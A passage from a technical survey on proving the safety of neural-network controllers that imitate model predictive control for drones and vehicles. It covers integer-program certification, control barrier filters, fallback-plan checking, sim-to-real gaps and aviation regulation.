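The expert fits into the same framework if its dynamics and limits are linear and its cost is quadratic. A plan is then optimal exactly when it satisfies some linear conditions and, for each limit, either the plan touches the limit or loosening the limit slightly would not lower the cost. Another 0-or-1 variable for each limit records which is the case. The program can therefore include the expert's exact command without a separate search.

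Schwan and colleagues use this in two ways. First, they find the largest difference between the network's command and the expert's over all states in a region. This gives a proven bound on the error, which Hertneck and colleagues could only test on random runs. If the expert is a tube controller that tolerates errors of that size, the network steers the system into a small set around the target, where a linear controller takes over and brings it to rest.

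The second uses the expert's optimal cost J*(x) as the Lyapunov function. Take the best plan that starts with the network's command. J* falls if, in every state x,

(cost of that plan) − J*(x) ≤ (cost of its first step) − ε·‖x‖²

for some small positive ε. The left-hand side is the Q-loss on which Ghezzi and colleagues trained their networks, so the condition says how small that loss has to be for stability. The system might still leave the region while J* falls, so the guarantee covers only starts in a set J* ≤ c that fits inside it. This second program contains quadratic terms and takes longer to solve. In return, it certified controllers that an earlier method, based on the worst-case error and a Lipschitz constant, could not.

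The case study was a power converter. The encoding would not work with a ball-shaped obstacle, because the optimality conditions would then also hold for plans that are only locally optimal. The program could not distinguish the side on which the expert passes the obstacle from the other side.

### How far the integer programs scale

Solvers handle these programs by branch and bound. They first let each β take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a quick but loose bound, and then fix the variables one by one. How loose the bound is depends on m and M. For a unit with s = 0, whose true output is 0, the relaxed problem allows y up to 0.12 if m = −0.2 and M = 0.3, but up to 1.2 if m = −2 and M = 3.

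Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds*, measured the benefit of tighter limits. Their networks, each with 60 ReLUs, copied MPC for a linear system with four states and two commands. They trained 100 networks of each shape and gave the solver an hour per problem. The table shows how many problems it solved with limits from interval arithmetic and with exact limits, which require solving a small integer program for every unit.

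| Problem | Network | Solved with interval limits | Solved with exact limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error against the expert | 6 layers of 10 | 67 | 73 |
| Worst-case error against the expert | 1 layer of 60 | 19 | 25 |
| Bound on the state after 4 steps | 6 layers of 10 | 76 | 100 |
| Bound on the state after 4 steps | 1 layer of 60 | 100 | 100 |

Tighter bounds on the network did little to help the comparison with the expert. Sosnin and Tsay attribute this to the encoding of MPC, which those bounds don't simplify. The expert planned nine steps ahead with upper and lower limits on every state and command, so encoding it takes about 108 either-or variables, compared with 60 for the network.

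For the bound after four steps, exact limits cut the average solving time for the deep network from 996 seconds to 6. Computing the limits took 1,126 seconds, however, so they save time only if they are reused, for instance to bound the state in many directions. A faster method based on linear programs took 85 seconds to compute the limits and 272 to find the solution, and it solved 96 of the 100 problems.

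Hu and colleagues' quadrotor network has 64 ReLUs and six states, so comparing it with its expert this way would probably be near or beyond the practical limit.

### The largest set that any controller could keep

From some states, no controller can keep the system within its constraints forever. The maximal controlled invariant set contains all the states from which some sequence of allowed commands can. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates this set from inside and outside by dividing the state space into boxes.

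The inner approximation begins with all permitted states, grouped into boxes. The algorithm keeps a box if a single command is guaranteed to take every state in it into the current set. If a box fails, the algorithm halves it and tests the halves, discarding boxes that fail at the smallest size. Discarding boxes shrinks the set, so the algorithm retests the remaining boxes until nothing changes. The result is always a controlled invariant set, though it may be empty if the boxes are too coarse.

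The algorithm cannot test infinitely many commands, so it encloses the next state in a box whose sides move linearly with the command. The test result can change only when a side crosses the edge of another box. These crossings divide the commands into finitely many regions, and the algorithm needs to test only one command from each.

Computing the inner approximation took at most four seconds for a car that has to stay in its lane, with 1,024 divisions along each side of the state space. For a vehicle drifting in a turbulent flow, it took 80 seconds at that resolution and 34 minutes at 4,096 divisions. Both systems have two states. A full grid with 1,024 divisions per side has about a million boxes in two dimensions and 10¹⁸ in six. To handle a quadrotor, the method would have to save an enormous amount of work by splitting boxes only where necessary.

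The neural networks in these examples also model the vehicle's motion rather than control it. The computed set shows where a safe command exists, but an imitation controller could still choose a different one. A component that checks the controller's commands can use this set directly.

### Correcting the network's command

A safety filter sits between the network and the drone. In its most common form, it sends the drone the command u that minimises

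‖u − π(x)‖²

among the allowed commands that satisfy the barrier rule. If the network's command already satisfies the rule, the filter leaves it alone. For most vehicle models the rule is linear in u, so this is a small convex problem, much easier than planning a whole flight.

In the braking example, the filter only has to cap the acceleration. Suppose the drone is one metre from the zone and approaching it at 2 m/s, and the network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² towards it. The filter replaces this with braking at 2 m/s². If the network had commanded braking at 3 m/s², the filter would have left the command unchanged.

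The filter works for any network, including one that averages "left" and "right" and flies straight at a ball. The drone then brakes and stops in front of the ball, because the barrier rule favours neither side. It avoids the collision, but it may hover there and never reach its goal.

### One barrier for many obstacles

Researchers can design a barrier by hand for a drone that moves along a line, but a quadrotor's ability to stop also depends on its tilt and rotation. They can instead train a neural network to serve as h. Such a barrier is usually specific to one arrangement of obstacles, so a new arrangement requires retraining and new checks.

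In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) train a control barrier function (CBF) for a single spherical obstacle, using the drone's state relative to that obstacle, and then apply it separately to each obstacle on any map. They prove that this is valid if the relative coordinates contain enough information to predict their own rate of change. If the coordinates don't, the barrier rule has to hold for every possible value of the missing information.

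The bearing to the obstacle, for example, matters because it affects how hard an aircraft can brake. An aircraft flying up towards an obstacle can brake only by cutting its thrust, so gravity limits its deceleration to 9.8 m/s². One descending towards an obstacle can use its rotors and may brake harder. For a simplified aircraft moving in a vertical plane, Bhave and Khound trained one barrier that included the bearing and one that did not. They tested both from 65 states in which the aircraft was below an obstacle and moving fast, but braking alone would have prevented a crash. The aircraft crashed from 16 of these states with the barrier that lacked the bearing and from five with the barrier that included it.

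For a twelve-state quadrotor, the coordinates that worked express the obstacle's direction, the velocity and the direction of gravity in the quadrotor's own axes. Each simulated map contained one to four spheres. The quadrotor started from rest at 12 places on each of 48 maps, and it did not collide in any of the 576 runs.

The controller avoided collisions partly because of the barrier and partly because it simulated each command before carrying it out. If the simulated result was unsafe, it tried more cautious commands and, if those failed too, braked. Without this check, the quadrotor collided in five of 576 runs. With the check but no barrier rule, it collided in 10 or 23 of 288 runs, depending on how far ahead it simulated. With a hand-designed barrier and the longer check, it also had no collisions in 288 runs and reached the goal slightly more often.

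By the 3/n rule, 576 runs without a collision put an upper bound of about 0.5% on the collision rate if the runs are independent. If the outcome depends mainly on the map, the sample size is effectively 48, the number of maps, and the bound rises to about 6%.

A second experiment started the quadrotor close to an obstacle and moving towards it at up to 2.8 m/s. Of the 288 starts, only 48 lay in the barrier's safe set, and none of those led to a collision. The learned set is cautious, since it left out another 55 starts from which the quadrotor could have braked in time. The quadrotor crashed from 182 or 183 of the starts, depending on the check used, and braking could not have prevented any of these crashes.

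The barrier remains unproved for the quadrotor. Bhave and Khound tried to prove the rule over whole boxes of states only for two simpler vehicles, using a random sample of boxes. The proof succeeded on 99.6% of the boxes for a point that accelerates in a plane and 97.2% for the planar aircraft. For the quadrotor they tested single states, and at least 99% satisfied the rule. The theory also assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but the simulated controller held each command for 0.05 seconds. During that time h sometimes fell below zero, and in a few runs the drone came up to 25 centimetres inside the 40-centimetre margin around an obstacle.

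The quadrotor's underlying controller was conventional and hand-designed. The barrier rule would be the same for a neural imitation controller, but that controller might trigger it more or less often.

### Checking a whole plan

Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, do without a barrier function. They train the network to output all the commands of the expert's plan instead of just the first, which makes it possible to check the plan before the drone follows it. The controller always holds a fallback plan that it knows to be safe, and does the following at each time step:

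1. Get a new plan from the network for the current state.
2. Simulate the plan with the model f, and check that it respects every constraint and ends in the terminal set.
3. If it passes, keep whichever of the new plan and the fallback has the lower cost. Otherwise keep the fallback.
4. Carry out the first command of the plan it kept.
5. Make the next fallback from the remaining commands, and add one command from a simple controller that keeps the drone in the terminal set.

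The last step uses the same argument as the predictive controller's guarantee, so the controller always has a safe plan. The cost comparison also ensures that the drone converges to its target. The theorem assumes a safe plan at the start, which is easy to find for a hovering drone, and a model that predicts the motion exactly. It holds for any network, even an untrained one.

Hose and colleagues simulated a ten-state quadcopter with a wall 14.5 centimetres beyond its target. They trained a network with about a million weights on 9.6 million expert plans. For random test states, 72% of the network's plans passed the check. When the drone always followed the network, 84.8% of flights were safe. With the check, all flights were safe, and the drone followed the fallback 8.16% of the time. In one flight, the network's plans were safe for the first 0.6 seconds, and the unchecked drone hit the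 wall 0.3 seconds later. The checked drone followed its fallback for three time steps and avoided the wall.

The network took 0.065 milliseconds per step on a laptop processor and the check took another 0.146, thousands of times less than the optimisation. The solver in this comparison was unusually slow, partly because it started every search from scratch.

The controller may use the fallback even when the network is not about to cause a crash. On a chemical reactor, it used the fallback 48.8% of the time, nearly always because the fallback scored better on the control objective.

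The scheme suits obstacle avoidance particularly well, because simulating a plan shows whether it enters a ball-shaped obstacle as easily as whether it crosses a wall. The theorem doesn't require convex constraints. Suppose the current plan passes the obstacle on the left, and the network then produces the average of a path on the left and one on the right, which runs into the obstacle. The new plan fails the check, so the drone keeps following the current one. The check also has to cover the motion between time steps, or it could accept a plan that briefly enters the obstacle between them.

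### Training the copy to need less correction

A filter does least harm when it rarely acts. Meinert and colleagues therefore included their filter's rules in the training of their spacecraft controller. The network copied a predictive controller, first by behaviour cloning and then with a version of DAgger. During the second stage, the training loss had three parts:

imitation error + λ₁·(violation of the barrier rule)² + λ₂·(violation of the Lyapunov rule)²

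The last two parts are zero whenever the network's command obeys the rules. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ doubled after every round, so training first emphasized imitation and then put increasing weight on safety.

Over 50 simulated runs, the filter made smaller corrections to this network than to one trained on imitation error alone. The researchers note that ordinary DAgger might reach a similar level with more rounds, so the benefit may be mainly faster training. A behaviour-cloned network without a filter left the narrow cone required for the spacecraft's final approach.

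On a small microcontroller, the network and filter together took 28 milliseconds on average and 33 at most. That is fast enough for a spacecraft that updates its command ten times a second, but not for Sun and colleagues' quadrotor, which needed a new command every 10 milliseconds.

Another way to train for safety is to compute in advance which states the vehicle should be in at each time step. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) start from a planned path and work backwards from the goal. For each time step, they compute a set of states from which some command safely leads into the next set. They train a network to steer from each set towards the centre of the next. They demonstrate the method on a simple car model, and the guarantee for the trained network is statistical.

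In October 2026, Cao and Borrelli's *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* went further by removing the filter after training. Their network learned to race a simulated car by copying a predictive controller. Each training step to reduce imitation error was followed by up to eight steps to make the network's commands safer. In each of those steps, a filter found the safe command closest to the network's own, and training moved the network towards it. A command counted as safe if the car could then brake and steer to the middle without leaving the track.

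| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 (26%) | 5.171 s |
| Expert with a filter | 0 of 120 | 5.219 s |
| Ordinary imitation | 55 of 360 (15%) | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (7%) | 5.189 s |
| Imitation with safety steps, no filter | 7 of 720 (1%) | 5.139 s |

Copying a safe expert did not make the network safe, because small errors still took the car off the track. The safety steps worked better and did not increase lap time. Meinert and colleagues added a penalty for unsafe commands to the imitation loss, but violations still occurred in 5.8% of episodes, even with the best penalty weight.

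Cao and Borrelli also prove that their method converges to safe commands on the training states, but the proof doesn't apply to the racing network because it assumes that each safety step mainly changes the commands that need correcting. In racing, only 6% to 7.5% of the states needed correction, and about nine-tenths of each change affected the commands at other states. The improvement came largely through the training data. A safer network visited different states during DAgger, and an ordinary network trained from scratch on those states violated the limits in only 13 of 360 episodes.

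A violation rate of 1% per episode is still far too high for a drone flying near people, and the researchers describe a filter that runs during flight as a sensible fallback.

### Whether a filter makes proofs about the network unnecessary

There are good reasons to think that a proof about the network is redundant if a filter guarantees safety whatever the network commands. Hose and colleagues' theorem covers a network with a million weights, while the proofs for quadrotor networks mostly cover networks with a few thousand weights, over about a second of flight from a tiny set of starting states. Retraining the network doesn't invalidate the filter, and a new obstacle requires only a new constraint. In the racing experiment, an expert left the track in a quarter of its runs, and adding a filter eliminated its violations.

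But the filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Suppose the braking drone approaches at 5 m/s and its filter delays full braking until 3.47 metres from the zone. If a tailwind reduces its deceleration from 3.6 to 3.0 m/s², the drone enters the zone at about 2 m/s. A designer can assume the weaker braking from the start, but the drone then has to begin braking 4.17 metres from the zone. In Hose and colleagues' scheme, a gust can push the drone to a state from which neither the network's plan nor the fallback is safe, and they leave such errors to future work. A proof about the network has the same weakness because it also uses a model, so model error is not a reason to prefer the proof.

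Computing time is a problem for some filters. Hose and colleagues' check runs a single simulation of fixed length, but a predictive filter that searches for the nearest safe plan must solve an optimisation problem during flight, which the network was meant to avoid. Solving even a small barrier problem adds time. In the spacecraft study, a network without a filter took an average of 1.3 milliseconds and a maximum of 2.9 on a desktop computer, while the network with its filter took an average of 5.8 and a maximum of 17.8.

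The filter also needs a safe fallback for when no command satisfies every barrier rule. This can happen with several obstacles, even if each rule is easy to satisfy alone. Bhave and Khound assume that a command satisfying all the rules exists, and this assumption failed at only one time step in their 1,152 quadrotor runs from rest. Their maps had at most four spheres, all stationary. Hovering is a good fallback among fixed obstacles, but a person could still walk into the drone.

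The strongest reason to care about the network itself is that a poor one needs frequent correction by the filter. The filter chooses commands for safety, so a drone that it corrects constantly may make little progress. Meinert and colleagues applied their filter to a simple controller that had no information about the keep-out zone. The spacecraft stayed safe, but it skimmed along the zone's boundary while its commands chattered. A filter can also steer an imitation controller into states that its training data didn't cover, where the network makes larger errors and needs even more correction.

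If a finite-time enclosure proves that the network obeys the barrier rule on every flight from X₀, the filter will not have to act during those flights. The drone then has two protections against a collision, the proof and the filter, but a wind that the model leaves out could make both fail at once.

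## How well the proofs hold on real aircraft

A proof about a neural controller applies to a real aircraft only as far as the proof's equations describe how the aircraft behaves. *E2E-Fly* (2026), which presents a system for training quadrotor controllers in simulation and then flying them, attributes the gap between simulation and reality mainly to inaccurately modeled dynamics, delays and sensor noise. Most of these differences make a proof too optimistic. Few researchers have tested verified controllers on hardware, and one of the most informative comparisons used a small car.

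### What a proof assumes

Five assumptions matter most when a drone has to avoid an obstacle:

- Exact state: most of the quadrotor proofs give the network the drone's true position and velocity, but a real drone has only estimates. An error of five centimetres can put the drone five centimetres closer to a ball than the network's inputs indicate. An error in the other direction may do no harm, but a guarantee has to cover the bad case, so a proof that leaves out estimation error is too optimistic.
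- Instant response: even in the twelve-state model, the rotors produce the commanded thrust and torque at once. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) simulates rotors that approach the commanded thrust with a time constant of 30 milliseconds, and *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (2026) uses 12.5. Once thrust has settled, such a lag has cost about as much as a delay of the same length, so this assumption is also optimistic.
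- No delay: a real command is based on a measurement that is already out of date, so the drone reacts later than the proof assumes.
- Bounded wind: a proof is too cautious if the real wind is weaker than its bound and too optimistic if it is stronger. A drone that tilts by at most 20 degrees needs 3.5 metres to stop from 5 m/s in still air. If wind pushes it forward with a quarter of its weight, it needs about 11.
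- Known obstacles: if a ball is ten centimetres closer to the drone's path than the proof assumes, the drone has ten centimetres less clearance. A person walking towards the drone at 1 m/s uses up a metre during a one-second proof. An obstacle that the model leaves out has no protection at all.

Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 5 m/s, and 50 milliseconds pass between a measurement and the rotors' response to it. The drone travels 25 centimetres in that time. If the proof assumed no delay and left 20 centimetres of clearance, the drone can hit the wall. If the controller starts to brake at the last possible moment, 3.5 metres away, the drone reaches the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

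A delay does less harm in a swerve. A drone that rolls by 20 degrees when it is 3.13 metres from a ball's centre is 0.70 metres to the side when it draws level with the ball. If it starts the roll 0.25 metres later, it is 0.59 metres to the side, which is 11 centimetres inside the forbidden zone. A verifier can account for a known delay by adding the commands that have not yet taken effect to the state, but it then has more variables to enclose.

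An outer approximation overestimates the set of states a drone can reach, which leaves an accidental margin against other errors. In the earlier example of a drone braking in front of a wall, tracking placed the furthest drone 1.8 centimetres beyond its true limit. An engineer can't rely on this margin, because a better verifier would remove it.

*How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026) reports that when a controller is close to instability, the same software packages built for two types of processor can produce different simulated flights.

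### Verified in simulation, then flown

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, October 2026) reports flights of quadrotor networks that had passed a statistical test in simulation. The networks read all twelve state variables and set the four rotor thrusts. They learned through an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that work better, not by imitating a model predictive controller. The flights therefore test whether results from simulation carry over to a real aircraft, but they don't test imitation.

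A network passed if random simulated flights showed, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of flights would break a limit or perform worse than a stated minimum. The simulator added random errors of about 5% to the sensor readings and 1% to the commands.

Cao and colleagues compared a plain network with one that adds corrections to a linear controller designed from an approximate model of the drone. In simulation, the combined design passed the test at all five network sizes, with both 50 and 100 commands a second. The plain network passed at three sizes with 50 commands a second and at four with 100.

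The researchers then flew the best verified controller of each design between waypoints in an indoor cage. The plain network completed the task, but the combined design crashed at both command rates. Cao and colleagues blame the crashes on the linear controller, whose model did not match the real drone well enough. In a detailed simulator with the manufacturer's model, the combined design again did better than the plain network.

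The design that crashed therefore did better in the simulated tests. The random errors in those tests average out over a flight, but an error in the model can push the drone the same way at every step. A network that imitates MPC could have the same weakness, because MPC optimises its commands for its own model.

### A racing car in a corridor

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, verified neural networks for a small racing car and then used them to drive it. A car has simpler dynamics than a quadrotor, and these networks were trained by reinforcement learning rather than imitation. The work is relevant to drones because the networks steer using laser distance readings, as several of the obstacle-avoiding drones did, and because the researchers ran each network repeatedly on hardware.

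The car drives through corridors with right-angled turns at up to 2.4 m/s. A network converts 21 laser readings into a steering angle, and in the model, every reading is the exact distance to a wall. The researchers wanted to prove that the car never comes within 30 centimetres of a wall for seven seconds, from any starting point in a strip 20 centimetres wide. They divided the strip into pieces 5 millimetres wide, or 2 millimetres where that failed. The tool Verisig proved the property for ten of the 12 networks but had not finished after ten hours for the other two, even with pieces 1 millimetre wide.

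Each network then drove the car ten times in a real corridor of the same dimensions with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with them exposed. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified with 5 mm pieces | 64 of 70 (91%) | 52 of 70 (74%) |
| Three verified with 2 mm pieces | 26 of 30 (87%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
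| Two not verified | 19 of 20 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

With the surfaces covered, the car was safe in 109 of 120 runs, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to laser faults they could not eliminate. They conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the model fits the surroundings. But the runs show only that the model was accurate enough for most runs when the lasers worked. They don't show that the verified networks were safer, because the unverified ones did just as well.

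With the surfaces exposed, the car was safe in only 72 runs. When a surface deflects a laser ray, the sensor reads that direction as open space, and the car may steer into the wall. One verified network was safe in none of its ten runs and another in two, while one unverified network was safe in eight. These crashes don't contradict the proofs, which assumed accurate readings.

Networks that Verisig could verify in larger pieces did better with the surfaces exposed. The gentler reactions that make a network easier to verify may also help it cope with a false reading. But six of those seven networks came from the same training algorithm, and the seventh was safe in only two runs, so the algorithm may explain the difference.

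Removing five laser readings at random near the turn produced similar crashes in simulation. A model can therefore include the fault, but Ivanov and colleagues could not train a network that tolerated it. A drone with laser sensors could misread reflective surfaces in the same way. Its lasers also change direction when it tilts to brake or swerve.

### A gliding drone with realistic aerodynamics

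A more accurate model would reduce the mismatch with the real aircraft, but it can also make a proof much harder. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) studies a centimetre-scale glider based on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. It steers by shifting its centre of mass, and the network has to keep it on a straight, descending line.

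The network has only 11 hidden units. It learned by behaviour cloning from a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change, but does not plan ahead. The six equations of motion are far more complicated than those of the quadrotor benchmarks, because lift and drag depend on the angle at which the air meets the wing.

CORA, which succeeded on the twelve-state quadrotor benchmark, could not handle the glider's full equations. Even after Kessler and colleagues simplified the formula for the wing's angle and divided the starting set, some calculations took more than eight hours. They could vary only the starting height, from 1.43 to 4.29 in the model's units. When they allowed ranges for several state variables, the enclosure grew exponentially until the program crashed.

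CORA proved that one network, trained to respond less sharply to small changes in its inputs, brings the glider from these starting states to within two units of the line after 20 seconds. CORA could not prove the same for an ordinarily trained network, though the researchers note that the two networks may also have differed in how well they learned the task.

A separate tool, Marabou, checked the networks' commands without using the equations of motion. It could prove that a network always pitches the glider up when it is too low, but only for gliders at least 42 units below the line. That distance is about the full horizontal range of the training flights. Kessler and colleagues call regions this wide useless in practice. All the work used a two-dimensional model without turbulence and included no real flights.

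### Allowing for errors in the estimated state

In November 2025, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, replaced the assumption of exact state knowledge with a bound on the estimation error. Their method computes a value V(x, t), the smallest distance to an obstacle during the rest of the journey if every error and disturbance is as harmful as possible. It starts at the end, where V is the current distance l(x), and works backwards in short steps of length Δt:

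V(x, t) = min( l(x), V(x, t + Δt) + Δt·H )

H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d)

Here x is the true state, x + e is the estimate that the controller receives, and d is a disturbance. f gives the state's rate of change, and ∇V describes how V changes with the state. The vehicle is safe if V is positive at the start. The worst e is hard to find exactly when the controller is a neural network, so Lin and colleagues use a network verifier to bound the commands for all possible estimates and assume the worst command within those bounds.

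The method was first applied to a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centre line from camera images, and a simple formula uses these estimates to steer. If the aircraft starts on the centre line, it provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds as long as the estimation errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68% of the errors seen in test images.

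The 99.68% figure is the chance that the error on a single image stays within the bounds, not the chance of a safe run. If the camera took ten independent images a second, a 20-second run would have a 47% chance of at least one error outside the bounds. Such an error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

The other case is a network that copies MPC to steer a simulated lunar rover around obstacles at 1 m/s. With the headlights off, the possible error in the rover's estimated position grows by ten centimetres a second in each direction. The set of starting states that the method could not prove safe was consistently larger for the network than for the MPC it copies, so the network had less provable tolerance for estimation error. The difference came partly from imitation errors and partly from loose bounds on the network.

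Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs of the expert from each grid state, with random estimation errors, but missed many unsafe states that their method found. This happened because random errors tend to cancel out, while the worst errors keep pushing the rover in the same direction.

In a simpler test with one obstacle, the older verification tool NNV 2.0 gave unsafe sets 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the new method's. The new method stores V on a grid, so its accuracy depends on the grid spacing. With 100 points per variable, a quadrotor with twelve state variables would need 10²⁴ grid points. Both case studies were simulations of ground vehicles.

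### Enclosures fast enough for training and planning

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, May 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool designed to speed up safety checks. It combines Taylor models of the drone's motion with linear bounds on the network, and keeps the models' polynomials simple enough for a graphics processor to handle many starting sets at once. In one test, it bounded two seconds of flight by six interacting quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, in 0.2 seconds. The position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated flights.

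DiffReach can also calculate how a small change in the network's weights would change the enclosure. Shen and Chou used this to train a quadrotor network with the loss

imitation error + λ·log(1 + total width of the enclosures)

The network copied a conventional controller rather than MPC. The extra term slightly reduced tracking performance but made the enclosures much tighter. Over the standard test period, the median volume of the enclosures was 1.9 times that of the simulated flights. When the period was five times as long, the median rose to 18.6 times the simulated volume, and 42% of the test cases had an infinitely large enclosure, which gives no useful bound. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the median to 6.2 times and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%.

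Shen and Chou also built a planner that penalises any plan whose enclosure touches an obstacle, and a simulated quadrotor used it to fly around a sphere. The enclosures hold for a learned model of the drone's motion, so the guarantee doesn't cover differences between that model and the real drone. Shen and Chou did not fly a real quadrotor. Their hardware demonstration used a robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block and replanned about ten times a second, and they describe its evaluation as qualitative.

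### Why camera-based copies are harder to verify

A network that reads the state has six or twelve inputs, while the quadrotor in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) flies through gaps using camera images of 81,920 pixels (320 by 256). For the racing car, Verisig completed 98 of the 100 pieces of a proof with 41 laser readings but could not complete one with 61.

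A proof also needs a formula for what the sensor measures in each state. In the corridor, the distance to a wall follows from simple geometry, but an image also depends on lighting, texture, blur and everything else in view. A pixel at the edge of a tree can change from dark to bright when the drone moves by a millimetre. If a verifier bounds each pixel separately, it has to include images that no camera could take, and the network may respond to some of them with a dangerous command.

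Lin and colleagues avoid modelling the image by bounding the error in the estimated state. This works only if one component estimates the state and another chooses the command, because a network that turns images directly into commands has no state estimate to bound. Even with separate components, the bound comes from test images and may not hold in different light or surroundings.

Researchers sometimes bypass the camera in hardware tests too. In *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal*, a real quadrotor flew through a real gate, but the network received a clean silhouette of the gate rendered from motion-capture data. Geometry determines that silhouette, so it could be easier to model in a proof than a photograph would be. The proof would still not cover extracting the silhouette from a real image.

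### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for learned systems. It published detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, but they are still proposals.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) classifies AI systems by the role people have. Level 2 systems act under human oversight, while at Level 3 people have little or no ability to intervene in real time. A network that steers a drone around obstacles would probably count as Level 3 unless someone supervises the flight. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, but in June 2026 the agency proposed extending it to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, with comments due by August 12.

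The paper calls for evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain", including robustness tests, control of the training data and monitoring after deployment. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. For a neural controller that imitates MPC, the training data would include the states in which the MPC controller was queried and the commands it gave.

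A reach-avoid proof covers only the starting set, disturbance bounds and obstacle positions it assumes. The starting box in the quadrotor comparison is too small to serve as a real drone's operational domain. An applicant would also need evidence that the drone behaves like the model.

EASA has considered mathematical proofs as part of this evidence. In a 2023 project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, EASA found that such methods can help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. The demonstration used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. EASA also concluded that the tools need further development to handle larger networks.

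Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reports that the first learned function EASA expected to certify warns that an aircraft may overrun the runway, and the next detects other air traffic. These functions also do not steer an aircraft around obstacles. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, continuous safety assessment would support the traffic detector once it was in service.
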